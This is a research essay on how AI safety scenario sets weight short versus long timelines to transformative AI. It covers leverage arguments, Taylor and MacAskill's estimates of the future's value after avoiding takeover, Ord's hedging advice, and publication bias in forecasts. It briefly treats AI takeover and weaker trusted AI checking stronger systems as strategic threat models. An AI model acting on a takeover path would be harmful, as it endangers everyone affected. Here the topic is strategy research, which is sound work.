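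Someone who then tripled the weight of early arrival because it was neglected would put 86% of current effort into it and would be counting the shortage of time twice. It would be legitimate to increase the weight if early arrival were more dangerous, because danger doesn't go away when more people start work.

A single researcher is too small a part of the field to change how neglected a problem is. Kidd therefore suggests that newcomers write down their credence in AGI by each of three dates, make a plan for each, and follow the plan with the highest product of credence and impact. If this rule is applied directly to branches, the result depends on how the branches are divided. A short branch with a score of 0.6 gets nothing against a single rival with 0.8, but everything if that rival is split into two branches with 0.4 each. Under the proportional rule, it gets 43% either way. Kidd's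 rule is safer when the options are plans, because two branches that require the same plan then count together. Kidd also asks readers to consider what would happen if the whole field followed the rule.

### Can work on late arrival wait?

If AI comes late, there will be time to change plans, but nobody can go back and prepare for an early arrival. Delaney counts this as a reason to start with short timelines. This premise is the most persuasive one for detailed research, because researchers will know more about late-arriving AI when it is closer.

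Ord made the same point in 2014, in an article for the Global Priorities Project. He thought specific research done too early might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, since it could address the wrong risk or the wrong kind of AI. But he thought other work gains from an early start, including building a movement, setting its direction and acquiring skills or influence. For example, an hour of early recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord advised the field to favour this sort of work for the next decade and leave more of the specific research until afterwards, a period that began in about 2024.

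Some work must also happen in a fixed order. Forethought notes that a political candidate may need years in a state office before reaching an influential national one, and that a strong AI safety community in China would probably take a long time to build. Neither could start in 2040 and be ready for an arrival in 2045. Ord was least certain about this consideration, because the business examples he knew involved delays of only a couple of years. The consideration seems stronger for politics than for research, since doubling a campaign's budget doesn't bring the next election forward.

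It therefore makes sense to postpone some late-arrival work, but not the projects that need the longest lead times. A scenario set that left out late arrival because "there will be time for that" could mislead readers planning those projects.

### If AI comes late after all

Greenblatt expects work on short timelines to "transfer pretty well" to longer ones, and thinks the reverse is less true in practice. This difference could make the short branch the better place for the next hour of work, even though it is less likely. In the earlier example, work on the short branch scores 0.6 and work on the others scores 0.8. If short-branch work keeps half its value when AI comes late, it gains 0.4 and reaches 1.0. If late-arrival work keeps a tenth of its value when AI comes early, it gains 0.06 and reaches only 0.86.

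Methods for controlling or inspecting today's language models transfer well to late-arriving AI if it is a larger version of the same technology, but they may be almost worthless if the current approach to building AI reaches a limit and late-arriving AI requires a new one.

Some short-timeline work could do harm. A critic of Greenblatt's comment argued that Anthropic and other companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify moving to the frontier of AI development, and then push it forward. If, in the late branches, early work did a quarter as much harm as late-arrival work does good, its score would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. This objection applies much more to racing and emergency measures than to safety tests or monitoring.

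Preparing too late usually costs more than preparing too early, but not always by the same amount. Suppose each year of being ready too early costs e, and each year of being ready too late costs l. The best date to be ready is the one at which

P(AI has already arrived) = e ÷ (e + l).

If being ready too late is three times as bad as being ready too early, the best date to aim for is the 25th percentile of the timeline distribution. Delaney suggests that the AI safety field should perhaps focus on 30th-percentile timelines, which would be right if being late were about 2.3 times as bad. On the curve fitted to Ord's percentiles, that means being ready by about 2033, five years before his median.

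For some decisions, acting too early is worse than acting too late. If a health ministry plans to stop training radiologists because it expects AI to replace them, stopping a few years late would do little harm, but stopping too early could cause a serious shortage. If acting early were three times as harmful as acting late, the ministry should wait for the 75th percentile.

Preparing for AI to arrive early also carries a reputational risk. Cotton-Barratt worried that if enough people worked on early arrival, they would seem confident in it. If AI then didn't arrive early, it would be harder to get attention for later arrival, which he thought was more likely. He also thought concern for reputation could discourage worthwhile work. People hate to look wrong, so they may avoid spending twenty years on something that has a 1% chance of mattering, even when the stakes justify it.

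### From hours of work to stories

Greenblatt, Levin, Delaney and Kidd all discuss how people should spend their time. None of them argues that scenario sets should include more short timelines, so that conclusion is an inference from their arguments.

Work and stories differ in how quickly extra effort loses value. A hundred researchers on early arrival can study a hundred different problems, but a hundredth story about early arrival would add almost nothing. Suppose a set's remaining 80% is divided into a medium branch with 40%, a long branch with 25% and a plateau with 15%, all with a leverage of one. If each further story in a branch is worth half as much as the one before, the values are:

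| Branch | First story | Second story | Third story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Long | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Plateau | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Someone building a set of four scenarios would write two short ones, a medium one and a long one. The case for the extra short scenario assumes that the second short one is half as useful as the first. If it were less than a quarter as useful, the best set would have one scenario each for short, medium, long and plateau timelines.

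What readers already know also matters. Someone who has read *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* has already seen two short-timeline stories, so a third is worth only 0.15. For this reader, the builder should write the medium story first and the long one second. All seven published sets compared earlier have a short branch and none depicts an arrival after 2035, so most new sets are closer to this case than to one where readers have seen no scenarios.

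The plateau's rank depends mainly on whose leverage the builder considers. Cotton-Barratt left out the possibility that AI would not arrive within about 70 years, because current safety work would probably matter less in that case. A builder who did the same would never write a plateau scenario. But a finance ministry about to borrow against a boom in AI-driven growth has a lot to lose if progress stops. If the ministry gave the plateau a leverage of three as well, its score would be 0.45 and it would rise from last place to second.

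Scenarios set further in the future also need more explanation. Readers can fill in most of the background to a 2027 arrival from the news, but the writer has to supply it for a 2045 arrival. Forethought thinks that by then China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead, AI will probably have been part of ordinary life for years, and progress after automation will probably be slower.

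The predictability Greenblatt describes comes from knowing the companies, technology and politicians involved, which makes work on early arrival more effective but also means that a short-timeline scenario needs fewer pages. The builder can't fill all the saved pages with reliable detail about 2045, because a long description of a distant world is mostly guesswork. Two brief late stories with different leading countries would probably be more useful than one long story based on a single guess.

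Builders can also give a branch more attention without giving it more scenarios. In a workshop with 14 hours of discussion, participants could spend 43% of the time, or six hours, testing their plans against one short scenario and divide the other eight hours among the medium, long and plateau scenarios. A government could fund more emergency exercises for early arrival while publishing one scenario per branch.

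More short-timeline scenarios are worth writing when they would change what readers do. For example, *Pathways to short TAI timelines* describes Straight Path, where progress comes from larger computers, and New Engine, where AI speeds up its own research. Limits on computing power would probably slow AI more in Straight Path, so an official deciding on chip controls needs to see both. Such differences are more likely to matter when leverage is high, meaning that decisions made under short timelines have large effects. Two scenarios that differ only in whether a company automates research in March or October would rarely lead to different decisions.

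Leverage also doesn't explain why short scenarios are so prominent. In an online discussion about this, one participant defended the emphasis on worlds that require action now, but also wanted to help with longer-timeline equivalents of *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*. Another replied that short forecasts spread for reasons unrelated to strategy, so readers should correct for that bias before deciding how much extra weight early arrival deserves. That order is right because a bias towards surprising stories is unlikely to give short timelines the same extra weight that leverage would justify.

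A scenario builder who includes extra short-timeline scenarios should publish the probability and the leverage separately, so that readers who doubt the threefold leverage can still use the 20% probability.

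## Do longer timelines offer as much leverage?

The case for focusing on short timelines rests mostly on how much risk people can remove. Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill argue in a January 2026 research note for Forethought that this case leaves out how good the future would be once the danger had passed. If a world that avoids an AI takeover in 2035 is likely to turn out better than one that avoids it in 2027, the same cut in risk is worth more in 2035. By their estimates, this gives funders reason to shift towards later timelines, but experienced safety researchers still have good reason to concentrate on short ones.

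### Automated AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045

Taylor and MacAskill compare short, medium and long timelines, in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045 respectively. Their medium timeline counts as short under the labels used earlier to compare published scenario sets.

In the 2027 branch, one of today's leading American companies very likely develops transformative AI first. Better software then drives rapid progress, so one company or government may gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. No binding treaties cover transformative AI. The AI safety community is rich from its investments in AI companies but has too little time to spend most of the money well.

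By 2035, governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI at least as good as today's. The leading AI developer is probably still American, though perhaps a different company or a government project, and there may have been a brief AI winter. By 2045, the safety community has had about twenty years to learn and save money, but the important decisions may be made in China, where that money could achieve little.

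Taylor and MacAskill expect slower progress after automation in the later branches. If each improvement in AI is hard to make, automation arrives later and progress after it is slower. AI can also improve through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories, and AI will probably automate software, the fastest of these, first. This link between late arrival and slow takeoff supports much of their case, because a slow takeoff gives institutions more warning and more help from AI. *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2014) treated takeoff speed as a key difference between AI scenarios in its own right. If takeoff is just as sudden when AI arrives late, the later branches have less of an advantage.

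### Why each kind of impact has two terms

One way to improve the long-term future is to reduce the chance of an AI takeover. Another is to improve what happens if there is no takeover, for example by preventing a coup carried out with AI. Taylor and MacAskill call the results of the first "takeover impact" and the results of the second "trajectory impact".

Let P be the probability of avoiding takeover and K the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. K runs from 0, the value of a future after takeover, to 1, the best achievable future. The expected value is then P × K. In the newsletter edition, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a footnote gives the gain from acting as

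gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀),

where 0 marks the values without the action and 1 the values with it. The first product is takeover impact, and the second is trajectory impact.

If a safety team raises the chance of avoiding takeover (P) from 80% to 81% and K is 0.3, the gain is 0.003. If a dictatorship is likely to follow and K is only 0.15, the gain is half as large. Likewise, work on preventing coups is wasted in any world where AI takes over anyway. Most comparisons of leverage include only the change in P, which amounts to assuming that K is the same at every date.

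### The appendix, row by row

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated K at each date by guessing four probabilities and multiplying them. Each probability is conditional on no takeover and on everything in the rows above having gone well. They assume that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible. They set a fifth factor, the chance of reaching such a future if all four outcomes occur, to 1 at every date because they had no strong view on how it varied by date.

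| Probability of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
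| Product as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product recomputed | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.0436 | 0.0681 | 0.0420 |

**Concentration of power.** This means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. Taylor gives China a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of a decisive advantage at the three dates, and the United States 85%, 55% and 35%. A Chinese advantage leads to extreme concentration about half the time. With an American advantage, the risk of a coup is 22%, 10% and 7%. For 2027 the total risk is

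0.10 × 50% + 0.85 × 22% ≈ 24%,

which matches the 76% in the table. MacAskill also puts the risk at 50% under a Chinese advantage, and at 10–20% under an American one, depending on the year. Taking 20% for 2027 and 10% for the later dates comes close to MacAskill's figures, so it is possible to split both sets of guesses by country.

| Risk of extreme concentration through | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
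|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American advantage | 19% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 17% | 6% | 3% |
| A Chinese advantage | 5% | 15% | 25% | 2% | 7.5% | 15% |

The total is lowest in 2035 because the American risk has already dropped and the Chinese risk is still rising. If a Chinese advantage led to extreme concentration only a quarter of the time, 2035 and 2045 would be almost equally safe on this measure.

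The main other catastrophes are war and engineered pandemics. A later date allows more time for treaties and medical defences, but also more years in which people have dangerous AI tools and no superintelligence to help protect them. These differences are too small to affect the result much.

**Good enough values** means that some of the people who hold power would, after careful reflection, come to want something close to the best future. MacAskill's figures are much lower than Taylor's, partly because he thinks that perhaps only people with broadly utilitarian sympathies would qualify. A group of 100 rulers also falls outside the first row's definition of extreme concentration, and the smaller the group, the less likely it is to include anyone who qualifies. Taylor worries most about such small groups in 2027 and 2045, and also that leaders in 2027 might hastily lock in values that are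 not quite right.

**Reflection and bargaining.** People might settle their values too early, suppress important truths or fall for persuasive ideologies that AI helps to spread. Groups with different values might also fail to strike deals that would satisfy them all. Taylor thinks open societies are most likely in 2035 and fears AI-driven propaganda more at later dates. MacAskill is especially unsure about this row because state control of ideas might even help in a very hostile information environment.

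The last two rows account for most of the differences between dates. The first two alone would make 2035 better than 2027 by only 4% on Taylor's guesses and 6% on MacAskill's. Both rate 2035 as the best date, but Taylor prefers it to 2045 mainly because of the fourth row and MacAskill mainly because of the third. Taylor calls the numbers in every row after the first "illegible guesses".

### How much more risk must 2027 work remove?

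Work aimed at 2027 has more takeover impact than work aimed at 2035 if

risk removed in 2027 ÷ risk removed in 2035 > K in 2035 ÷ K in 2027.

With the published products, the right-hand side is 0.27 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 1.3 for Taylor and 0.068 ÷ 0.044 ≈ 1.5 for MacAskill. Someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 branch should prefer the 2027 branch only if the same effort would cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's.

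One of the published products is wrong. Taylor's 2045 column gives

0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40 ≈ 0.157,

not 0.14. A last factor of 35% would have given 0.14, so Taylor may have revised that guess without updating the total. The other products differ only slightly.

| Ratio of K | Published | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor, 2035 to 2027 | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| MacAskill, 2035 to 2027 | 1.54 | 1.56 |
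| Taylor, 2035 to 2045 | 1.93 | 1.75 |
| MacAskill, 2035 to 2045 | 1.58 | 1.62 |

So work on 2045 would have to remove 62–75% more risk than work on 2035, rather than the published 58–93%. The correction brings the two sets of guesses closer together but doesn't change the order of the dates.

None of these thresholds is large compared with the leverage some people claim for early arrival. If effort removed three times as much risk in 2027 as in 2035, adjusting for the value of the future would reduce that advantage to about twofold.

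The thresholds also exclude how likely each date is, a deliberate choice by Taylor and MacAskill. For someone who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, the recomputed thresholds halve to about 0.65 and 0.78, so 2027 would be the better choice even if work on it removed somewhat less risk. For someone who thinks 2027 is half as likely, the thresholds double to 2.6 and 3.1. The forecasts that Kokotajlo and Erdil gave in November 2026 differ by at least that much.

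Taylor and MacAskill warn against relying on their numbers. Before the exercise, they expected later worlds to be worth more because the short branch looked chaotic. They had not realized how much the chance of Chinese leadership would count against late dates. They say a slightly different model, or the same guesses made on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They think the useful result is the extra term in the calculation.

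### Researchers and funders

Takeover impact also depends on how much risk people can remove at each date. If advanced AI arrives later, resources have more time to grow first. Taylor and MacAskill estimate that the effective altruism movement, which supports much AI safety work, has grown 10–25% a year. If that continued, the movement would have two to six times as many resources in 2035 as in 2027. But in Cotton-Barratt's models each doubling of resources adds the same chance of success, and even a sixfold increase is only about two and a half doublings.

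That growth is far from guaranteed. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimates that the movement's funding grew roughly 37% a year from 2015 to 2021. Taylor and MacAskill point out that the total included $16.5 billion from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed, and that without this money funding grew 24% a year. The Center on Long-Term Risk had concluded that funders should probably be spending more already, and a lower growth rate strengthens that conclusion because money held back grows more slowly.

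If advanced AI arrives later, the safety community may also have less to do. Governments and other philanthropists will have had longer to notice the problem, so they may reduce more of the risk without its help.

Taylor and MacAskill think that researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once should concentrate on short timelines, because they may well remove 30–50% more risk in the 2027 branch. They advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. Before 2027, the shortage is of skilled people, and it would be hard to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars. If arrival is later and takeoff slower, there may be a long period in which AI can do safety research under human control. Funders could then pay for as many equally skilled AI workers as they could afford, without having to recruit or train them.

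According to their summary, the leverage for reducing takeover risk is highest when advanced AI is two to ten years away, with direct work most useful near two years and funding near ten. In January 2026 the end of 2027 was almost two years away, but by December it was just over one. If advanced AI arrives in 2027, only people already in the right jobs can do much, so their advice to researchers now fits arrival in about 2028 better.

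### Improving the future after 2035

For trajectory impact, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend focusing on timelines of ten or more years, such as arrival in 2045. The chance of avoiding takeover is probably higher by then, because more people will have worked on safety and a slower takeoff makes it easier to use weaker, trusted AI systems to check stronger ones. The best counterargument is that today's AI may be unusually safe because it learns about human values from human writing. A later design might be harder to align if, for instance, it were trained from scratch to win at strategy games.

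They can't tell whether people's ability to improve the future grows or shrinks with time. Researchers have only recently begun to analyse dangers such as AI-enabled coups, so they might find much better ways to help given another decade. But many safety researchers now work at or with the leading AI companies, and would have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

The note gives no numbers for this comparison. If the chance of takeover fell from 30% in the short branch to 5% in the long one, the chance of avoiding it would rise from 70% to 95%, a factor of 1.36. Losing just over a quarter of one's influence would cancel that advantage. If the chance of takeover instead fell from 90% to 50%, the chance of avoiding it would rise fivefold, from 10% to 50%. The recommendation to aim late is therefore much stronger for people who think early arrival would probably end in takeover.

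Low values of K also make work on raising K look better relative to work on avoiding takeover. With an 80% chance of avoiding takeover, raising K by 0.01 adds 0.008 to the expected value of the future. Raising the chance of avoiding takeover by one percentage point adds about 0.003 on Taylor's figures for 2035 and 0.0007 on MacAskill's. Nobody knows whether raising K by 0.01 is as easy as raising P by one percentage point. But someone as pessimistic as MacAskill about the default future has a strong reason to work on improving it, and so to pay more attention to later dates.

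Greenblatt focuses on short timelines. In a comment on Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he said the counterargument he found most sympathetic was that much of the work should go into improving the future, and that such work has more leverage in longer timelines. He accepted neither claim but was very uncertain about both.

### Is the field hedging or betting?

Ord reached a similar position by considering the width of timeline distributions, without estimating the value of the future. In his essay for Forethought, he supports hedging, by which he means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability warrants, because the world would be least prepared then. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little, but that specialists in AI risk may be betting on early arrival by choosing plans that work only if it happens. He isn't sure, because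 nobody can see all the work being done.

A commenter replied that the specialists are not hedging well either, because too many try to solve alignment, which is less likely to succeed in a short time, and too few try to delay AI. People who research other problems usually assume that there will be years to act on the findings. Ord and the commenter could both be right, since people can be preoccupied with AI arriving early and still choose projects that would fail if it did. Levin suspects that the safety field's allocation is already close to what his leverage weights imply. Delaney suggests measuring how much of the field's effort goes to each timeline, which would do more to settle the question than further argument.

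Ord points out how different the world of 2035 may be. Nine years before his essay, there were no large language models. He thinks people planning for 2035 should be more open to ideas that wouldn't work today and less keen on ones tailored to today's companies and politicians. He also thinks they should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is now in charge, and should avoid claims that would discredit them if AI came late.

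American controls on chip exports illustrate the risk of planning for one date. Ord reports that when the White House drafted them, it considered that they might push China to build its own chip industry, but it was focused on shorter timelines. By 2035, China would have had 13 years to build one.

Delay could also create opportunities. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord says that on a longer timeline, national or international projects may have replaced companies at the frontier, and mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters. A long-timeline scenario that kept today's companies and politics would leave out both possibilities.

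### Projects that pay off late

Some of the most valuable projects grow slowly. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 17 years later more than 10,000 people had joined. Ord also cites AI governance. The researcher Allan Dafoe was trying to establish it as a field about ten years ago, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. Both examples were picked after they had succeeded, so they show how much slow-growing projects can achieve but not how often they fail.

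Ord once thought there was no time to write another book about existential risk. He now reckons that a book keeps 80% of its expected value, because he puts the chance of transformative AI arriving first at one in five. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

A slow project has to be more valuable than a quick one to be worth choosing, because AI may arrive before it pays off. Let q be the chance of that happening, and assume that the slow project is then worthless, while the quick project always pays off in time. If leverage is equal at all dates, the slow project must be 1 ÷ (1 − q) times as valuable as the quick one to match it. If the quick project does three times as much good when AI comes early, the figure rises to (1 + 2q) ÷ (1 − q).

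| Forecast and project | q | Times as valuable, equal leverage | Times as valuable, threefold leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, five years | 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Curve fitted to Ord's percentiles, ten years | 43% | 1.75 | 3.3 |
| Greenblatt, five years | 50% | 2 | 4 |

Greenblatt's 50% is for the full automation of AI research, a lower threshold than Ord's. Even on Greenblatt's forecast, a slow project that is ten times as valuable is clearly the better choice, while one that is only twice as valuable is the worse choice once the quick project has three times the leverage. According to Wiblin, Ord accepts that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, but objects to telling everyone to choose projects that produce results within a year or two. He also thinks people confuse regret with error, since someone whose five-year project becomes obsolete will feel foolish but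 may still have made the right choice.

Slow research can still have value if AI comes early. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand an unfinished research programme to AI researchers as soon as these are capable enough, so that less depends on the AI's own judgment about what to study. If such a programme kept a quarter of its value in an early arrival, and also did three times as much good there, the figure of 4 in Greenblatt's row would fall to about 2.3. The argument doesn't help a politician who is still only halfway to high office when AI arrives.

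Levin similarly distinguishes between slow investments, objecting more to research aimed at late-arriving AI than to a master's degree. The degree is useful if AI arrives any time after graduation, whereas the researchers have to guess what late-arriving AI will be like and may duplicate work that many others will do later.

Ord prefers specialisation. The field should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible period, but individuals don't have to divide their own time among them all. Delaney agrees that people with identical forecasts should do different things. Staff at AI companies and in key government jobs should think mostly about very short timelines, and high-school students about longer ones, because many of them will be far more influential in ten years.

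### What has changed since 2014

Earlier work by Ord and Cotton-Barratt shows how much the advice depends on the dates people expect. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord advises building up supporters and influence before doing specialised research, because people can redirect that support and influence once a distant problem becomes clearer.

In a survey at that time, experts gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the leading researchers in the group. Most of the risk seemed to be 25 to 35 years away. A movement growing by 20% a year would become about 95 times larger in 25 years, unless it first ran out of receptive people, which Ord expected to happen eventually. From 2026 to Ord's present median of 2038, the same growth would make it nine times larger, and over five years only 2.5 times. Growth is still worth pursuing, but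 its advantage over direct work is much smaller than it once could have been.

Cotton-Barratt's period for early arrival covers the 20 years from 2015 to 2035, so it includes both the short and medium branches in Forethought's note. Only the 2045 branch counts as late. But he called the cut-off "somewhat arbitrary", and his argument from neglect also applies within the early period. Less work will be done before an arrival in 2027 than before one in 2035, so, other things being equal, an extra hour of work is worth more if arrival comes in 2027.

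Early arrival also looks more likely than it did. The researchers Cotton-Barratt consulted thought it only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. On the curve fitted to Ord's percentiles, arrival by 2035 has about a 40% chance and arrival in the following 50 years about 44%, a ratio of 0.9. With Cotton-Barratt's other median estimates unchanged, early work would be about 13 times as valuable as late work under his first model, up from 3.3. Under his second model, which had favoured late work, early work would be 2.7 times as valuable. The exact multiples are unreliable because those other estimates are more than a decade old and the safety field has grown a great deal since.

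Cotton-Barratt's most useful conclusion, which requires no new estimates, is that an exceptional opportunity in one period was often worth more than a typical opportunity in the other, because neither period offered several orders of magnitude more leverage.

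## Does who writes the scenarios decide which branches appear?

In the published sets, the omissions that are easiest to trace come from choices of method, such as how low the capability scale goes, rather than from authors' expectations about timelines. Those expectations could still easily tilt a set, because forecasters in different groups disagree about arrival dates by years and sometimes decades. Users narrow the range further when they choose which scenarios to test.

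### Who has a reason to write

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early arrival dates for advanced AI are published more often than late ones. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more cause for concern than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers probably prefer worrying claims. People are also keener to state beliefs they think others don't share, which favours very early and very late dates over those in between.

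Differences in motivation to write scenarios can skew the literature even if every author is honest. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers expect transformative AI by 2030, 40 expect it between then and 2045, and 40 expect it later or never. If 10% of the first group, 3% of the second and 1% of the third each write a scenario, the expected numbers of scenarios are 2, 1.2 and 0.4. About 56% of the scenarios would then depict arrival by 2030, although only 20% of the researchers expect it.

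AI Impacts looked for publication bias by comparing surveys with predictions that similar people had volunteered. Most people agree to take a survey before they see the questions, so strong views should have less effect on who takes part. The survey medians were up to two decades later than the volunteered predictions, and AI Impacts concluded that publication bias probably makes the median public statement less than a decade too early. The comparison was rough and controlled for very little. But even an eight-year bias would matter now, because Kokotajlo's early-2026 median and Ord's are eight years apart.

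People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to choose careers in it. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median among other AI researchers. AGI researchers also made 13 of the 41 public statements since 2000 in its dataset, a large share for a small subfield.

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) found a similar split on another question. They asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level. The median answer was 90% among people from AGI conferences and 50% among the most-cited AI researchers. The question assumed that human-level machines would exist, so disagreement about when they would arrive can't explain the gap.

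Neither result proves bias. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* considers selection and two other explanations, all of which would produce the same gap. AGI researchers may be overoptimistic about their own projects, as people usually are, or they may be close enough to the work to see progress before others do.

### Near horizons and dull stories

Governments often plan only a few years ahead, and both British sets and the OECD's end in 2030. The Government Office for Science adds short outlooks to 2040 but warns that outcomes become "significantly more uncertain" in them. The research groups' sets also stop by 2035, apart from one epilogue, so official authorship can't be the main reason the sets lack scenarios in which advanced AI arrives late.

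A near horizon doesn't explain the missing plateaus either. An AI plateau from 2028 to 2030 is much easier to believe in than one that lasts until 2100, so sets that end in 2030 ought to include more plateaus than sets that run longer.

Another possible explanation is that a stall makes a dull story, though two scenario sets include eventful ones. GO-Science asked its experts in 2023 to help choose five scenarios that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting", and deliberately left out any that were largely benign. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Both groups chose futures for their problems rather than their likelihood. Both still included a slow scenario, with a financial crisis in GO-Science's "AI Disappoints" and a stock market crash in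 one ending of the Centre's "The Plateau".

### What reviewers never saw

Reviewers might also remove a stall because they find it implausible. In the first British set, "plausible" meant that the experts consulted generally felt a scenario could happen. The same experts also voted on the final five, so they seem to have had a lot of influence over the branches.

But none of the 32 combinations the officials started with contained a plateau. The lowest outcome on the capability scale was "gradual improvement", and GO-Science listed continued progress at the frontier among the more certain trends that all five scenarios would assume. The experts who voted therefore never considered a plateau. Other experts had helped to define the scale, though, and they may have ruled out a plateau at that earlier stage.

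The assumption was reasonable, and AI did keep improving. However, GO-Science expected progress to continue "over the next few years", while the scenarios covered seven years. The evidence in 2023 supported improvement in the first few years much better than improvement all the way to 2030.

The Centre for Future Generations started with nine yes-or-no questions, which give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. One question was whether AI could speed up AI research at least threefold. In half of the combinations, 256, it could not. The Centre then discarded combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and two of its exclusions applied only to that slower half:

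- An escalating AI race between the United States and China seemed unrealistic if AI couldn't speed up research.
- The lack of a reliable way to make AI share its developer's goals seemed less critical if AI was less capable.

Applied strictly, these two rules leave 64 of the 256 slower combinations and all 256 of the faster ones, which cuts the slower share from 50% to 20%. The Centre's other listed exclusions don't depend on the speed of research, so they don't change this share. The Centre then grouped the remaining combinations by judgement, and one of the five resulting scenarios was "The Plateau". The two rules seem sensible, but they still removed three-quarters of the slower combinations without anyone estimating how likely those were. The Centre acknowledges that judgements of plausibility and relevance vary from person to person, and it asked 20 outside experts to look for gaps.

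### Sceptics who don't write scenarios

People who doubt that AI will arrive soon may publish just as much as those who expect it, but in a form that scenario builders overlook. AI Impacts gives an example from its own dataset. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test, a test of humanlike conversation, by 2029. AI Impacts recorded the bet as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor, because Kapor had only said when a machine would not pass.

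Much of the sceptical literature also consists of arguments about what a method can do, which don't imply a date. Sarma and colleagues describe a "plateau and insufficiency" camp, whose members think that scaling up current methods won't produce general intelligence. Some expect a few targeted innovations to be enough. Others think that current AI may be unable even to invent the designs that would replace it, so progress would have to wait for human breakthroughs.

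Sarma and colleagues also cite *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, to support the view that AI will spread slowly. They compare AI to electricity, which raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. A comparison limited to dated scenarios, like the one in which five of seven sets had no plateau, leaves out work like this essay.

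Including the essay wouldn't add a plateau branch, though, because AI can spread slowly while its capabilities keep rising. The essay supports a branch in which AI is highly capable but few organisations use it well. The Government Office for Science accepts that this could happen, but none of its scenarios depicts it. The three with more capable AI all score 4 or 5 out of 5 for adoption.

Scenario builders can correct for this by consulting people who write arguments as well as people who write stories. Sarma and colleagues, for example, thank both Narayanan and Kokotajlo for feedback.

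### From AI Disappoints to Slow Burn

The two British editions show how one institution changed its branches as AI improved. The second edition matches each new scenario with the most similar old one and gives reasons for the changes.

| First edition | Capability score | Second edition | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | Slow Burn | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | Open Frontier | 1 |
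| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Augmented Growth (new) | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | Transformation Economy | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | Take-Off | 5 |
| Average | 3.6 | Average | 2.6 |

The Government Office for Science replaced its AI Disappoints scenario with Slow Burn because it now considers AI "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", even if the most advanced abilities arrive late. Slow Burn focuses more on how companies could find new uses for existing systems without radical improvements in capability.

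The evidence justified a higher starting point, because real systems had already passed the level that AI Disappoints imagined for 2030.

The stated reason is weaker as a case for having no plateau at all. "Unlikely" is a judgement about probability, but the report puts the likelihood of each scenario outside its scope. An unlikely scenario can still be worth testing, and the office itself recommends exercises on low-probability shocks. The phrase "conclusively disappoint" also combines technical and financial disappointment. AI could stop improving and still be profitable, or keep improving and still lose investors a great deal of money. Better capabilities since 2023 are not evidence against a later plateau or crash, and Slow Burn does include a market correction in 2028.

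The table also counts against the idea that officials simply became more excited about AI. The number of slowdown scenarios rose from one to two, because the office lowered Open Frontier's capability score to make it a slowdown. The number with the top score fell from two to one. A score of 1 now stands for much more capable AI than it did in 2023, so the scenarios didn't become less advanced. But relative to the trend at the time of writing, the second edition has more scenarios with slow progress than the first.

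### The health department's three scenarios

Readers choose among branches too. The second edition includes a case study from the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the scenarios to test its own strategies. The department assumed high AI capability as a baseline. It used Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and left out both slowdown scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier.

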